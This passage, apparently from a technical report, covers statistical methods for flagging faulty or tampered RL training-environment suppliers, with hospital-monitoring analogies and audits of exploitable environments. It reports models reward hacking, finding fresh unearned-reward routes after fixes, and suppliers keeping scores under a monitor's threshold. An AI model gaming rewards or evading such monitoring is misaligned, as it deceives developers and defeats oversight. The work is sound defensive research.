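Environments also differ in how much data they have. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy discuss weights proportional to sample sizes or their square roots, and give a formula for the effective number of tests, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. If 20 of a supplier's environments have 6,400 rollouts each and the other 180 have 100 each, the 200 environments count as about 79 tests under square-root weights. Such weights are too extreme if stable differences between environments limit what additional rollouts can show. A developer could also weight by importance, such as each environment's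 share of training. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that a weighted average of e-values is still an e-value, as long as the weights don't depend on the results.

### Who counts as the supplier

The company that sells an environment may not have built it. According to Barber and Denain, data companies such as Mercor and Surge now sell environments and can staff a project quickly, and software companies probably often help build the environments that feature their products. Because contractors, resellers and product companies are involved, a delivery may contain work by several unrelated teams, and the same team's work may arrive under several names.

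Pooling is most useful when it groups environments by the people and code that could have caused the same fault. Suppose that a subcontractor built 200 environments whose scores are all 0.3 too high, and that each of the 20 suppliers delivered ten of them to the developer. Each supplier's score would rise by only 0.2, which nobody would notice. If the 200 environments were pooled by subcontractor instead, their combined score would be 4.24. Splitting one supplier's environments by team can also help. If A's whole excess came from one team that built 50 of its environments with a shift of 1.2, that team's score would be 8.5.

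A developer should therefore record several facts about each environment on delivery:

- the company that sold it and, if different, the one that built it
- the subcontractor or team that wrote the tasks
- the template and grading code, with their versions
- the delivery batch

The developer should record these in advance, because an analyst who invents groupings after seeing the scores can keep trying them until one looks bad. Each extra grouping also adds tests. After an acquisition such as Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, which Riley reported, the developer should keep the old labels and consider that staff from both companies may have worked on the newer environments.

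An environment that the developer bought from two resellers should count only once. Counting 100 environments twice would multiply their Stouffer score by 1.41 without adding any information. Near-copies, such as several clones of one website, should be counted separately, with their correlations included in the correlation matrix.

### Known faults of composite scores

Health services have long combined many measures into one rating. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) describes six common faults in such ratings, all of which could occur in supplier scores.

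Some hospital rating schemes don't publish their methods, and some include measures with no clear connection to quality, such as a hospital's profit margin. The choice of measures can also favour certain hospitals. In the US government's star ratings, 15 of 57 measures concerned heart and vascular disease. Among specialist hospitals, which report fewer measures, 87 percent got four or five stars, compared with 28 percent of all hospitals. For similar reasons, a supplier that makes only one type of environment could look better or worse than a general supplier, unless the developer compares it with others of its type.

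Missing data are harder to handle. Many schemes average only the available measures, and hospitals that reported on more areas got systematically worse star ratings. Environments can lack scores because they crash, run too slowly or have too few rollouts. If these environments are also the faulty ones, leaving them out makes their supplier look better. A developer should at least publish the share of missing scores beside each supplier's result.

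Banding, which replaces a continuous measure with a few categories, throws away information. In a British stroke rating, a hospital with a median treatment time just under 30 minutes gets 100 points, while one just over gets 90. Barclay and colleagues recommend interpolating between such cut-offs. Counting a supplier's environments above a threshold makes the same mistake as banding. For supplier A, the count of environments scoring above 2 should show an excess of 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 4.24 for the sum of the scores.

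The choice of weights, including equal weights, can determine how suppliers rank. One American safety index gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery because they were more common, regardless of the harm to patients. With enough freedom over the weights, a hospital could end up at almost any rank. A developer could weight environments by their share of training to measure the likely effect on the model, or by precision to measure the strength of the evidence, and the two methods could rank suppliers differently. Barclay and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with other reasonable weights and reporting how much the ranks change.

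The last fault is leaving out the uncertainty. About 30 percent of US hospitals could be expected to change their star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. A report that included the uncertainty would give supplier A's average shift as 0.3, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.44 if environments are independent, or from 0.06 to 0.54 if the correlation between them is 0.01. A ranking of suppliers would be misleading about B, because the highest of the 18 clean suppliers typically has a Stouffer score of about 1.8, and B, at 1.42, would probably rank below at least one of them.

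## Deciding which suppliers to flag and which environments to name

After scoring both suppliers and environments, a developer has to decide which suppliers to flag and which of their environments to name as abnormal. The developer can test the suppliers first and then the environments within the flagged ones, but the second step has to be stricter than usual because both steps use the same data.

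In the running example, each supplier has two p-values, one from Stouffer's sum and one from the smallest p-value among its environments. The developer doubles the smaller of the two to allow for running two tests. If environments are independent, that gives 0.00002 for supplier A and 0.0000002 for supplier B. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent compares the two smallest of the 20 supplier p-values with 0.005 and 0.010, so it flags A and B.

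### Why the usual level fails after selection

Suppose all 20 suppliers are clean, each has 200 environments, and the developer examines any supplier that has an environment with a p-value below 0.0005. A clean supplier has about a 10 percent chance of being selected this way, so the developer selects about two. Running Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent inside each selected supplier flags any p-value below 0.10/200, which is also 0.0005. Every selected supplier therefore gets at least one named environment, and every named environment is a false positive. The false share still averages about 10 percent over all 20 suppliers, because the 18 unselected suppliers have no errors, but it is 100 percent among the suppliers the developer selected.

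*Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) shows how quickly the problem grows. In its example, every hypothesis is null, and the analyst selects the groups whose smallest p-value is below 0.05, then runs a Bonferroni test at 5 percent within each. With 100 groups of 20 hypotheses, an average of 7.6 percent of the selected groups contain a false finding. With groups of two, only about a tenth of the groups are selected, and the average rises to 50.6 percent.

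*Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) describes a cruder version, in which an analyst gives Benjamini–Hochberg only the 1,000 smallest of a million p-values. If all million null hypotheses were true, those 1,000 p-values would all be below about 0.001. At a 10 percent limit, the procedure compares the largest p-value it is given with 0.1, so it would flag all 1,000.

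### The Benjamini–Bogomolov correction

The remedy is to multiply the error limit by the share of suppliers selected:

1. Select suppliers by a rule fixed in advance. Call the number selected $R$, out of $m$.
2. Inside each selected supplier, run Benjamini–Hochberg at the level $Rq/m$ instead of $q$.
3. Name the environments that pass, and name nothing in the other suppliers.

In the running example, the developer selected 2 of 20 suppliers, so the level is 10% × 2/20 = 1%. With 200 environments per supplier, the cut-off for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $0.00005k$. B's fourth abnormal environment, which scored 3.9, has a p-value of 0.000048 against a cut-off of 0.0002, so the procedure names all four. The first environment from A would need a score of about 3.9 to be named, but A's highest score is typically around 3.0. The procedure names none of A's environments, and in repeated draws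 it would name one about 3 percent of the time.

The proof resembles the one for Benjamini–Hochberg. Suppose we hold fixed the p-values of all suppliers but one. Those p-values determine how many suppliers, $k$, the developer selects if the remaining one is among them. The developer then tests within that supplier at level $kq/m$, so its expected false share is at most $kq/m$. That share has weight $1/k$ in the average over selected suppliers, so it contributes at most $q/m$ to the expected average. The sum over all $m$ suppliers is therefore at most $q$.

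This argument requires that suppliers are independent and that changing a selected supplier's scores can't change the number of suppliers selected, as long as that supplier stays selected. Benjamini–Hochberg meets the second condition if each supplier's p-value comes only from its own environments, but may not if the developer estimates the correlation from the other suppliers' scores. For rules that don't meet this condition, Benjamini and Bogomolov replace $R$ with the smallest number of suppliers that the rule could select while still including the supplier being tested. That number is at least one, so the level never needs to be below 0.5 percent here, and even at that level the procedure names all four of B's environments. They also prove a version for positively dependent p-values, which covers some of the effects of a shared judge model.

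The guarantee applies to the share of false findings averaged over the selected suppliers, which can differ greatly from the share in the combined list. In one of the paper's examples, 36 groups have one correct finding each and four groups have ten findings each, half of them false. The average false share is 5 percent, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26 percent, are false. The average suits a developer that sends each supplier its own report, but the combined share matters more if a single team will inspect the whole list.

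We can also correct each p-value for the selection. *Post-selection estimation and testing following aggregated association tests* (2017) calculates p-values conditional on the group having passed its overall test. Suppose a supplier entered the second step only because one environment had a p-value below 0.0005. That environment's conditional p-value is its original p-value divided by 0.0005, so 0.0004 becomes 0.8. B's environment at 3.9 doesn't need this correction, because the one at 6.1 would have got B selected anyway. The drawback is that selection can use up most of the information and leave little for the second test, as *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) notes.

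### A flagged supplier with no named environments

Benjamini and Bogomolov note that when effects are weak, a test may show that a group contains a real effect without showing where it is. The evidence against supplier A likewise concerns its collection as a whole, so the developer should next inspect a random sample of A's environments. Inspecting the highest-scoring ones would add little if the shift is uniform, and the findings would generalize poorly to the rest of the collection.

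Inspecting a small sample is often enough to find a widespread fault. If a recognisable fault affected a quarter of A's 200 environments, ten random inspections would miss it only about 5 percent of the time. If it affected all of them, one inspection would find it. It is harder to recognise a fault that moves the score by only 0.3 standard deviations.

A wrongly flagged supplier with no named environments counts as zero error in the Benjamini–Bogomolov average. The correction therefore doesn't protect suppliers from false flags, and the first step, flagging suppliers, needs its own error limit. The result of that step also depends on the correlation between environments. At a correlation of 0.01, supplier A's doubled p-value is 0.014, which is above the cut-off of 0.010, so the developer would flag only B.

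### Testing down a tree

*Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) describes a different approach. The developer runs Benjamini–Hochberg on the suppliers, then on the environments of each flagged supplier, and so on through any further tiers. Every run uses the same false discovery rate level, which the developer sets lower from the start instead of tightening it for environments when few suppliers are flagged.

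The usual target is the share of false findings among outer nodes, which are findings with no further findings below them. In the running example, these are supplier A itself, which has no named environments, and supplier B's four environments. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) gives the bound as $2Dq\delta^*$ when every test is run at $q$, where $D$ is the number of levels and $\delta^*$ is usually near 1 and never above 1.44. With two levels and $\delta^*$ taken as 1, a 10 percent target means running every test at 2.5 percent. That still flags A and B and names B's four environments.

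Lynch and Guo (2016) point out in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* that the proof assumes all the p-values are independent. A supplier score calculated from its environments' scores isn't independent of them. Goldstein, Korol and Reiner-Benaim (2014) cite simulations in *Two-Stage Genome-Wide Search for Epistasis* in which the method also works under weak dependence. Using fresh rollouts for the second step would reduce the dependence, but any stable peculiarity of an environment would still appear in both batches.

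Testing from the top down can also miss strong evidence at lower levels. In simulations on a tree of 19,154 disease codes, *Filtering the rejection set* found that Yekutieli's method did better than the paper's own method when the 50 real effects were clustered in one branch, but worse when they were scattered. If the developer had scored suppliers by Stouffer's sum alone, supplier B's score of 1.42 would not have passed the first step, and the developer would never have tested B's environment that scored 6.1. It is therefore worth running ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg on all 4,000 environments as well.

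*Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) extends the Benjamini–Bogomolov correction to more than two levels by multiplying the shares selected along each branch. Suppose B built its environments from five templates of 40 each, and all four abnormal environments came from one template. If the developer flags only that template, its environments are tested at a level of 10% × 2/20 × 1/5 = 0.2%. This level is spread over 40 environments instead of 200, so adding templates to the tree leaves the cut-offs unchanged.

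### The p-filter

The p-filter limits the false share of named environments and the false share of flagged suppliers at the same time. Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, give each supplier a p-value by Simes's method:

$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_k \frac{n\,p_{(k)}}{k}$$

This is the lowest limit at which Benjamini–Hochberg would flag anything from that supplier. The p-filter names an environment only if its own p-value is at most $t_{\text{env}}$ and its supplier's is at most $t_{\text{sup}}$. A supplier counts as flagged only if at least one of its environments is named. The algorithm finds the largest pair of thresholds for which

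$$\frac{4{,}000\,t_{\text{env}}}{\text{environments named}} \le 10\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{20\,t_{\text{sup}}}{\text{suppliers flagged}} \le 10\%$$

It starts with both thresholds at 10 percent and lowers them in turn until both conditions hold.

In the running example, the p-filter flags supplier B and names the same four environments. Suppose a clean supplier also had one environment at 3.75, with a p-value of 0.00009. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would flag that environment as its fifth. The supplier's Simes p-value would be about 0.018, above the cut-off of 0.010 for a second supplier, so the p-filter would flag neither the supplier nor the environment. In one simulation, Barber and Ramdas placed 55 real effects in ten of 100 groups. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg found slightly more of the effects but also flagged too many groups that had none. The p-filter and the Benjamini–Bogomolov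 method gave almost identical results, and both controlled the share of flagged groups that had no real effects.

The p-filter still limits errors when the p-values are positively dependent, including across suppliers. It also works with overlapping groupings, so a developer could limit errors by supplier, subcontractor and template at once. But it can't flag supplier A, whose Simes p-value is about 0.24. Even with a lower supplier p-value, it would flag A only if one of A's environments also met the environment-level threshold. A developer who wants to detect thinly spread faults needs a separate supplier test.

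### At least how many?

All the supplier tests so far check whether at least one environment is abnormal. An honest company that sells hundreds of environments can easily have one. If honest suppliers had visible defects in 1 percent of their environments, 87 percent of suppliers with 200 environments would have at least one defective environment. A sensitive enough test would flag nearly all of them, and the largest suppliers would be the most likely to be flagged.

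A partial conjunction test asks whether at least $k$ of the $n$ environments are abnormal. The null hypothesis is that fewer than $k$ are. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) describes the construction, which sets aside the $k-1$ smallest p-values and pools the remaining $n-k+1$. If fewer than $k$ environments are abnormal, at least $n-k+1$ are clean, and the p-values left in the pool are no smaller than those of that many clean environments. With Bonferroni pooling, the result is

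$$p^{k/n} = (n-k+1)\,p_{(k)}$$

With Stouffer's rule, the developer drops the $k-1$ highest scores and adds the rest. The table uses the version that suits each supplier and assumes the environments are independent.

| At least $k$ abnormal | Supplier B, Bonferroni | Supplier A, Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | about 0.7 | 0.0002 |
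| 10 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.06 |

The developer can raise $k$ until the test fails. According to *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012), the last $k$ that passes at 5 percent is a lower limit on the number of abnormal environments, with 95 percent confidence. The limit is four for B and about 18 for A, although all 200 of A's environments are shifted. A's limit drops to about nine at a correlation of 0.01 and to zero at 0.05. If the developer calculates limits only for the two flagged suppliers, the selection problem returns. To correct for this, the developer can test at 5% × 2/20 = 0.5%, which lowers the limits to three for B and about 11 for A.

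The developer should choose $k$ based on the defect rate it is willing to accept. At a rate of 1 percent, an honest supplier of 200 environments has four or more defects about 14 percent of the time and eight or more about 0.1 percent of the time. B's four therefore justify withdrawing and inspecting those environments, but not yet dropping B. A supplier of 2,000 environments would have about 20 defects at the same rate, so a comparable $k$ would be around 35.

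These tests are very cautious towards suppliers with no faults. For $k=4$, the nominal 5 percent error rate applies to a supplier with exactly three glaring faults. The Bonferroni version would flag an entirely clean supplier of 200 independent environments only about three times in ten million. Dey, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, treat this caution as a loss of power. It is one in genetics, but the caution is welcome before accusing a supplier. They also note that the Bonferroni version is valid under any dependence, while Simes's needs a form of positive dependence and Fisher's needs independence. An e-value version, which averages the $n-k+1$ smallest e-values, is also valid under any dependence, but for B at $k=4$ it gives only about 10.

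### Error rates and costs for suppliers

With only 20 tests, the false discovery rate is a coarse guide. Benjamini and Hochberg justified it partly by arguing that one false finding matters less when there are many findings. Here there are only two, and a third supplier would be flagged with a p-value as high as 0.015. About a quarter of the time, at least one of the 18 clean suppliers would have a p-value that low by chance. That risk is acceptable if flagged suppliers are inspected, but not if they are suspended.

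Bonferroni at 5 percent sets the cut-off at 0.0025 for every supplier. With so few tests, this raises the required score only from 2.3, at the second Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off, to 2.8. Supplier A still passes if environments are independent.

Benjamini (2008), commenting on Efron's work, recommends using the false discovery rate to assemble a pool of candidates but accepts that the local rate may help the person who then has to decide. For suppliers, the equivalent of the local rate is the probability from the hidden-state model, which the developer can combine with costs. The costs below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

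| Action | Supplier is sound | Supplier is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2,000 |
| Inspect a sample, suspend if it shows a fault | 40 | 600 |
| Suspend now | 1,000 | 200 |

Doing nothing about a compromised supplier costs 2,000, while replacing its environments costs 200. Wrongly suspending a sound supplier adds 800 in delays and disputes to the replacement cost. An inspection costs 40 and finds a real fault 80 percent of the time, so the expected cost of inspecting a compromised supplier is 40 + 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 600. If $P$ is the probability that the supplier is compromised, the expected costs are $2{,}000P$ for doing nothing, $40 + 560P$ for inspecting and $1{,}000 - 800P$ for suspending. Inspecting has the lowest expected cost when $P$ is between about 3 and 71 percent.

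The next table applies these costs to supplier A, using the hidden-state model's likelihood ratios and a prior of 1 percent.

| Assumed correlation between environments | Probability that A is compromised | Do nothing | Inspect | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 40 | 51 | 984 |
| 0, 0.01 or 0.05, equally plausible | 12% | 240 | 107 | 904 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 340 | 135 | 864 |
| Estimated from the 18 clean suppliers | 94% | 1,880 | 566 | 248 |

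At 12 percent, a clean inspection would lower the probability to about 2.7 percent, just below the level at which another inspection would be worthwhile. At 94 percent, a clean inspection would lower the probability only to 76 percent, and the developer would suspend A anyway. But the 94 percent figure assumes that honest suppliers differ no more than chance predicts, and it counts a carelessly written template as "compromised". A developer who doubts either point could stop training on A's environments during the inspection, which avoids most of the damage without accusing anyone.

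The calculation is most sensitive to how often inspectors find existing faults. If they found 20 percent of them instead of 80 percent, inspection would be the cheapest choice only between about 11 and 39 percent.

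## What inspections after a flag have found

Whether an inspection is worthwhile depends on how common faults are and how often inspectors find them. This report has so far used invented figures for both. Real figures exist for English hospitals, whose regulator ran a comparable system for years and followed up on what it flagged. Researchers have also audited training environments, though not to test a monitor.

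### Two hundred thousand mortality charts

In 2007 the regulator, then called the Healthcare Commission, began to watch death rates in 160 hospital trusts, the bodies that run one or more hospitals each. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how it sorted patients into about 1,200 groups and kept a chart for each group in each trust, or up to 200,000 charts at once. If $z_t$ is the score in period $t$, the chart shows

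$$C_t = \max\{0,\ C_{t-1} + \delta(z_t - \delta/2)\}$$

The chart's value is the logarithm of the running likelihood ratio from repeated testing, except that it never falls below zero, so a trust's good years can't hide a later decline. The regulator set $\delta$ to 2, so a score of 2 adds 2 to the value and any score below 1 lowers it.

The statisticians first used a false discovery rate procedure to set the alarm threshold, but the threshold changed with the data, which was hard to justify to a general audience. Keeping false positives below 10 percent had usually put the threshold near p = 0.001, so the regulator fixed it there.

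These numbers are not quite consistent. At p = 0.001, about 200 of 200,000 normal charts should be above the threshold at any one time, and the false share stays below 10 percent only if some 2,000 charts are above it in total. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter, probably partly because the regulator merged small patient groups, which left fewer charts. The 10 percent figure explains the choice of threshold but is not a measured error rate.

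Analysts checked each alert for innocent explanations, such as the way a trust recorded its data or an unusual mix of patients. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they pursued 42 with the trusts concerned. They first asked for more information, which in many cases explained the alert. In 2009–10, about 30 percent of alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

A parallel system at Imperial College London has a longer record, with 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016 (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018, *National hospital mortality surveillance system*). The system covers 122 diagnoses and procedures, and is set so that each chart has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per year. With 154 trusts, that should produce at most 19 false alarms a year if the model of ordinary variation is right. The system raised about 90 alerts a year, so chance would explain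 roughly a fifth of them.

The researchers also read the regulator's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had asked trusts to investigate 154 of them, and most trusts responded by reviewing patients' notes.

| What the trust reported | Share of 154 alerts |
|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 69% |
| Errors in how it coded diagnoses | 50% |
| Failings that may have affected patients' outcomes | 25% |
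| Nothing to improve, or only an unusual mix of patients | 13% |

Trusts that alerted repeatedly for the same condition within a year found problems with care less often than those that alerted once (52 percent against 75 percent). The numbers are small, but a lasting peculiarity in a trust's patients or records could repeatedly set off the same chart. The letter to the trust typically went out 15 weeks after the chart crossed the threshold, which is slow by the standards of a training run.

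### One failing hospital and eleven blameless doctors

The best-known success of these systems is Mid Staffordshire, a trust that had been triggering alerts in both since mid-2007, for several kinds of patient. The trust repeatedly blamed coding errors, which was plausible, since half of the alerts that Cecil and colleagues studied did involve them. After multiple alerts and poor responses, the regulator opened an investigation in March 2008. It found sustained excess mortality, especially among emergency patients, and many organisational failures. A supplier's first explanation for a flag will often be right too, so a developer needs to decide in advance how many such explanations it will accept before it inspects the environments itself.

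Detection also depended on how the limits were corrected for overdispersion. In data on emergency deaths from the third quarter of 2006, Mid Staffordshire was outside the 99.8 percent limits with the additive correction but inside them with the multiplicative one.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a chart of this kind could in theory also have exposed Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, by the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. The public inquiry into his case commissioned a pilot to find out how many innocent doctors such a chart would flag. The pilot used records from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 doctors and allowed for both overdispersion and multiple testing.

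Twelve doctors crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. The pilot couldn't adjust for this because the records contained little about patients beyond their age. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would flag nearly 300 innocent ones. Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such charts should be used only to select cases for further investigation, which should proceed cautiously and in stages.

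### Why the regulator also inspected at random

The regulator ran a separate screening programme to choose which trusts to inspect. Each trust publicly declared which of a set of core standards it met. The regulator compared these declarations with a weighted sum of scores for each standard, and inspected the 10 percent of trusts whose declarations looked most doubtful. It also inspected a random sample of the remaining trusts, at first 10 percent and later 7.5 percent.

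In 2006 inspectors found that trusts in the high-risk group had failed to meet 26 percent of the standards inspected, although the trusts had declared them met. The figure was 13 percent in the random sample. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.008).

The 26 percent alone would say nothing about whether the screening worked, because inspectors might have found as many failures anywhere. The random sample shows that the score doubled the rate of discovery. It also gives an idea of what the score missed. If the inspections were comparable, the high-risk tenth of trusts accounted for only about 18 percent of all wrong declarations:

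$$\frac{0.1 \times 26}{0.1 \times 26 + 0.9 \times 13} = 0.18$$

When the random inspections found problems that the score had missed, the regulator used those cases to choose better data for the next round.

Imperial's alerts have no such comparison, so Cecil and colleagues say they can't tell whether trusts that never alerted had the same problems. They cite another study that found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled, so a careful review might well find something to improve at any hospital. Reviewers who know about an alert may also look harder for problems.

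A later score failed when tested against inspection results. After a public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, the regulator, by then the Care Quality Commission, introduced Intelligent Monitoring (UKRI, *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*). It gave each trust 0, 1 or 2 points on each of about 150 indicators and added them up without weights. The regulator had also committed to inspecting every trust whatever its score, so outsiders could compare the scores with the inspection results. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared them for 103 inspections.

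| Risk score | Inspections | Rated "requires improvement" or "inadequate" |
|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1–3) | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| Low (bands 4–6) | 53 | 43 (81%) |

Inspectors found poor care in 78 percent of the high-risk trusts and slightly more often in the low-risk ones. Someone who saw only the high-risk results would have concluded that the score was excellent. The score was somewhat better at identifying the very worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in the highest band "inadequate", compared with 7 of the other 76, though this difference could be chance. Griffiths and colleagues can't say whether the fault lay in the score, its data or the inspectors' ratings. They suggest that when poor care is this common, inspecting all trusts in turn or choosing them at random may be better than targeting those rated high-risk.

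A developer can copy the random sample with little extra effort. In the running example, a team that could inspect 20 environments a week had only four worth choosing by score. If it picked the other 16 at random, it would have 144 random inspections after nine weeks. That is about the number needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 26 and 13 percent. Inspectors shouldn't know which environments were chosen at random, so that they inspect them all equally carefully.

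Random inspections can also add environments that pass to the reference set for conformal p-values, which would otherwise consist mostly of short and simple environments. But they are a poor way to find rare faults. A random sample of 144 of the 4,000 environments would have only a 14 percent chance of including any of supplier B's four abnormal ones. Even if all 144 were sound, up to about 80 in the whole collection could still be faulty, at 95 percent confidence.

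### Audits of training environments

*Avalon-M1* reports one of the broadest audits. The company General Reasoning checked for identical scores and other suspicious patterns, examined the best-scoring sessions in each of its 147 training environments, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs. It made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. If each environment has its own repository, more than three quarters of them needed a fix. Many environments had several kinds of issue.

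| Issue | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Reference answers, rubrics or hidden test names shown to the model | 60 |
| Failures that ended sessions | 49 |
| Repeat submissions graded again | 48 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| Ungraded input that ended the episode | 24 |
| Conflicts between agents working at the same time | 24 |
| Honest work blocked, or results hidden | 23 |
| Constant answers that earned much of the score | 16 |
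| Forbidden use of existing tools or libraries | 15 |
| Solutions recoverable from the surroundings | 14 |
| Poorly designed rewards | 11 |
| Failures of a language-model grader | 11 |
| Unstable or empty task lists | 3 |
| Stored answers to public test cases | 2 |

Some of these faults are reliability problems that don't reward bad behaviour, but the most common one could reward it. Many types of fault were first found in rollouts rather than in code review, so an inspector who only reads the code will miss some.

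Faults also cluster, which is a reason to group environments by shared code as well as by seller. All 48 environments with the repeat-submission issue got the same fix, through a shared software kit. In one public coding collection, 519 of 2,698 tasks still contained the reference solution.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, looked for tasks that a model could pass without solving them as intended. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told several models to look for ways to cheat. After more than 40,000 attempts, they had 395 candidates. They attacked these again with more attempts, checked some results by hand, and confirmed 331 tasks as exploitable, or 18 percent. (The earlier figure of 323 out of 1,968 comes from largely the same tasks, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

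They also give rates for each benchmark, which is the closest any of these audits comes to a comparison of suppliers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 200 | 24.0% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 17.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, original | 233 | 15.5% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 12.9% |

The differences are barely larger than expected by chance. A standard test of whether all five share one rate, which ignores the overlap between some of them, gives a p-value of about 0.10. Comparing only the highest with the rest gives about 0.03 after correcting for having picked it out of five. If commercial suppliers are this similar, a supplier's exploitability will be weak evidence of its intentions.

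Rajan's audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, settles more cases by running the code. A patch that passes a task's tests counts as an exploit only if it behaves differently from the reference fix. Rajan also examined rollouts that had earned a reward in public training data and had language models judge whether the differences in behavior made the patch wrong.

| What Rajan examined | Faults | Share |
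|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified tasks, weaker attacker | 11 of 49 | 22% |
| The same tasks, stronger attacker | 28 or 29 of 49 | 58% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE tasks | 9 of 112 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks | 2 of 62 | 3% |
| Rewarded rollouts, SWE-smith | 60 of 873 | 7% |
| Rewarded rollouts, R2E-Gym | 26 of 485 | 5% |
| Rewarded rollouts, Open-SWE-Traces | 9 of 384 | 2% |

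The first two rows describe the same tests with different attackers, so an exploitability rate means little unless the attacker is identified. The attacker had also seen part of the reference fix, and the stronger model's rate fell to 32 percent when it had not. SWE-bench Pro V2 still had faults in 23 of 100 tasks after its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. The rates for rewarded rollouts are lower, probably because many models solve a task honestly even when they could cheat. These rates are more relevant to a monitor, which can only detect faults that affect behaviour.

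Inspectors can also be wrong. An earlier version of the audit counted 14 exploitable tasks out of 49, but in three of them the supposed exploit was the correct fix. In one test of repairs, a language-model judge classified 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the code confirmed only one fix. A developer that asks a supplier for repairs should therefore test them by running the code.

Suppliers' private environments may be better or worse than these mostly public ones. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes what companies offer, based on Auriel W's experience with reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. The common problems it lists include out-of-date data, incomplete resets between episodes and graders that check only a superficial sign of success. As a rule of thumb, Auriel W recommends that teams repair an environment before blaming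 the model if the environment causes more than 5 percent of episodes to fail. This is one practitioner's impression, but the audits also found that ordinary carelessness is common.

### Carelessness is the likelier explanation

None of these audits attributes a defect to sabotage, although none was designed to establish intent. If careless faults are much more common than tampering, a high supplier score is more likely to reflect carelessness. Suppose, with invented rates, that one supplier in five has a careless fault running through much of its work, one in 1,000 has tampered with its work, and both would affect scores in the same way. For supplier A, the likelihood ratio was about 13 when the correlation between environments was uncertain. The probability that A has some widespread fault, careless or deliberate, is then 77 percent, but the probability that it has tampered with its environments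 is only 0.4 percent.

Under the earlier cost table, a developer would suspend A at 77 percent, because the table treats every compromised supplier alike. A careless supplier can usually repair its template, so careless and deliberate faults should have separate entries in the table. A developer can't tell the two apart from the scores, but sometimes can from an inspection. A grader that accepts poor work from anyone looks like a mistake, while one that rewards a single unusual phrase is harder to explain as one.

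Common defects can also distort the empirical null, because Efron's method fits it by assuming that at least 90 percent of cases are normal. If 20 percent of environments had faults that raised their scores by one standard deviation, a bell curve fitted to the middle of the histogram would have a centre of about 0.19 and a standard deviation of about 1.08, instead of 0 and 1. The score of Supplier B's environment would then drop from 3.9 to about 3.4, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent would usually no longer flag it.

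Exploitable environments distort the fit only if the model exploits them, so the current majority of normal scores may be larger than the audits suggest, though it could shrink during a run. Random inspections would reveal a decline if inspectors looked at recent rollouts as well as the environment as delivered.

### Suppliers and models can adapt

A hospital has some influence over its records, but it can't easily hide deaths, and most hospitals want to know why their patients are dying. A supplier writes both the task and the grader, so it controls much of the data used for monitoring. If a dishonest supplier knew the statistic and the threshold, it could keep each environment just below the threshold. Even an honest supplier might respond to a flag by making whatever change lowers its score, without fixing the fault.

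The hospital regulator generally published its methods, but it worried about revealing too much and withheld the screening data until inspections were over. A developer could likewise tell suppliers what counts as a defect without telling them which statistics it computes. Random inspections are the hardest to evade because a supplier can't predict which environments the developer will inspect.

In *Avalon-M1*, the model being trained often found another route to an unearned reward after one was closed, so a repaired environment needs to be scored again. Bercovich and colleagues also tested how well a language-model judge recognised cheating. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it caught 82 percent of cheating rollouts when given the model's reasoning, and 44 percent when given only actions and their results.

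Whether the judge sees the model's reasoning matters less for an environment score than for a single rollout. If the model cheats in 10 percent of 400 rollouts, the judge would mark about 12.7 percent of them when it sees the reasoning and 8.9 percent when it doesn't, compared with 5 percent in a clean environment. Before any correction for overdispersion, the environment would score about 7.1 with the reasoning and 3.6 without it.

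### No direct test of a supplier score

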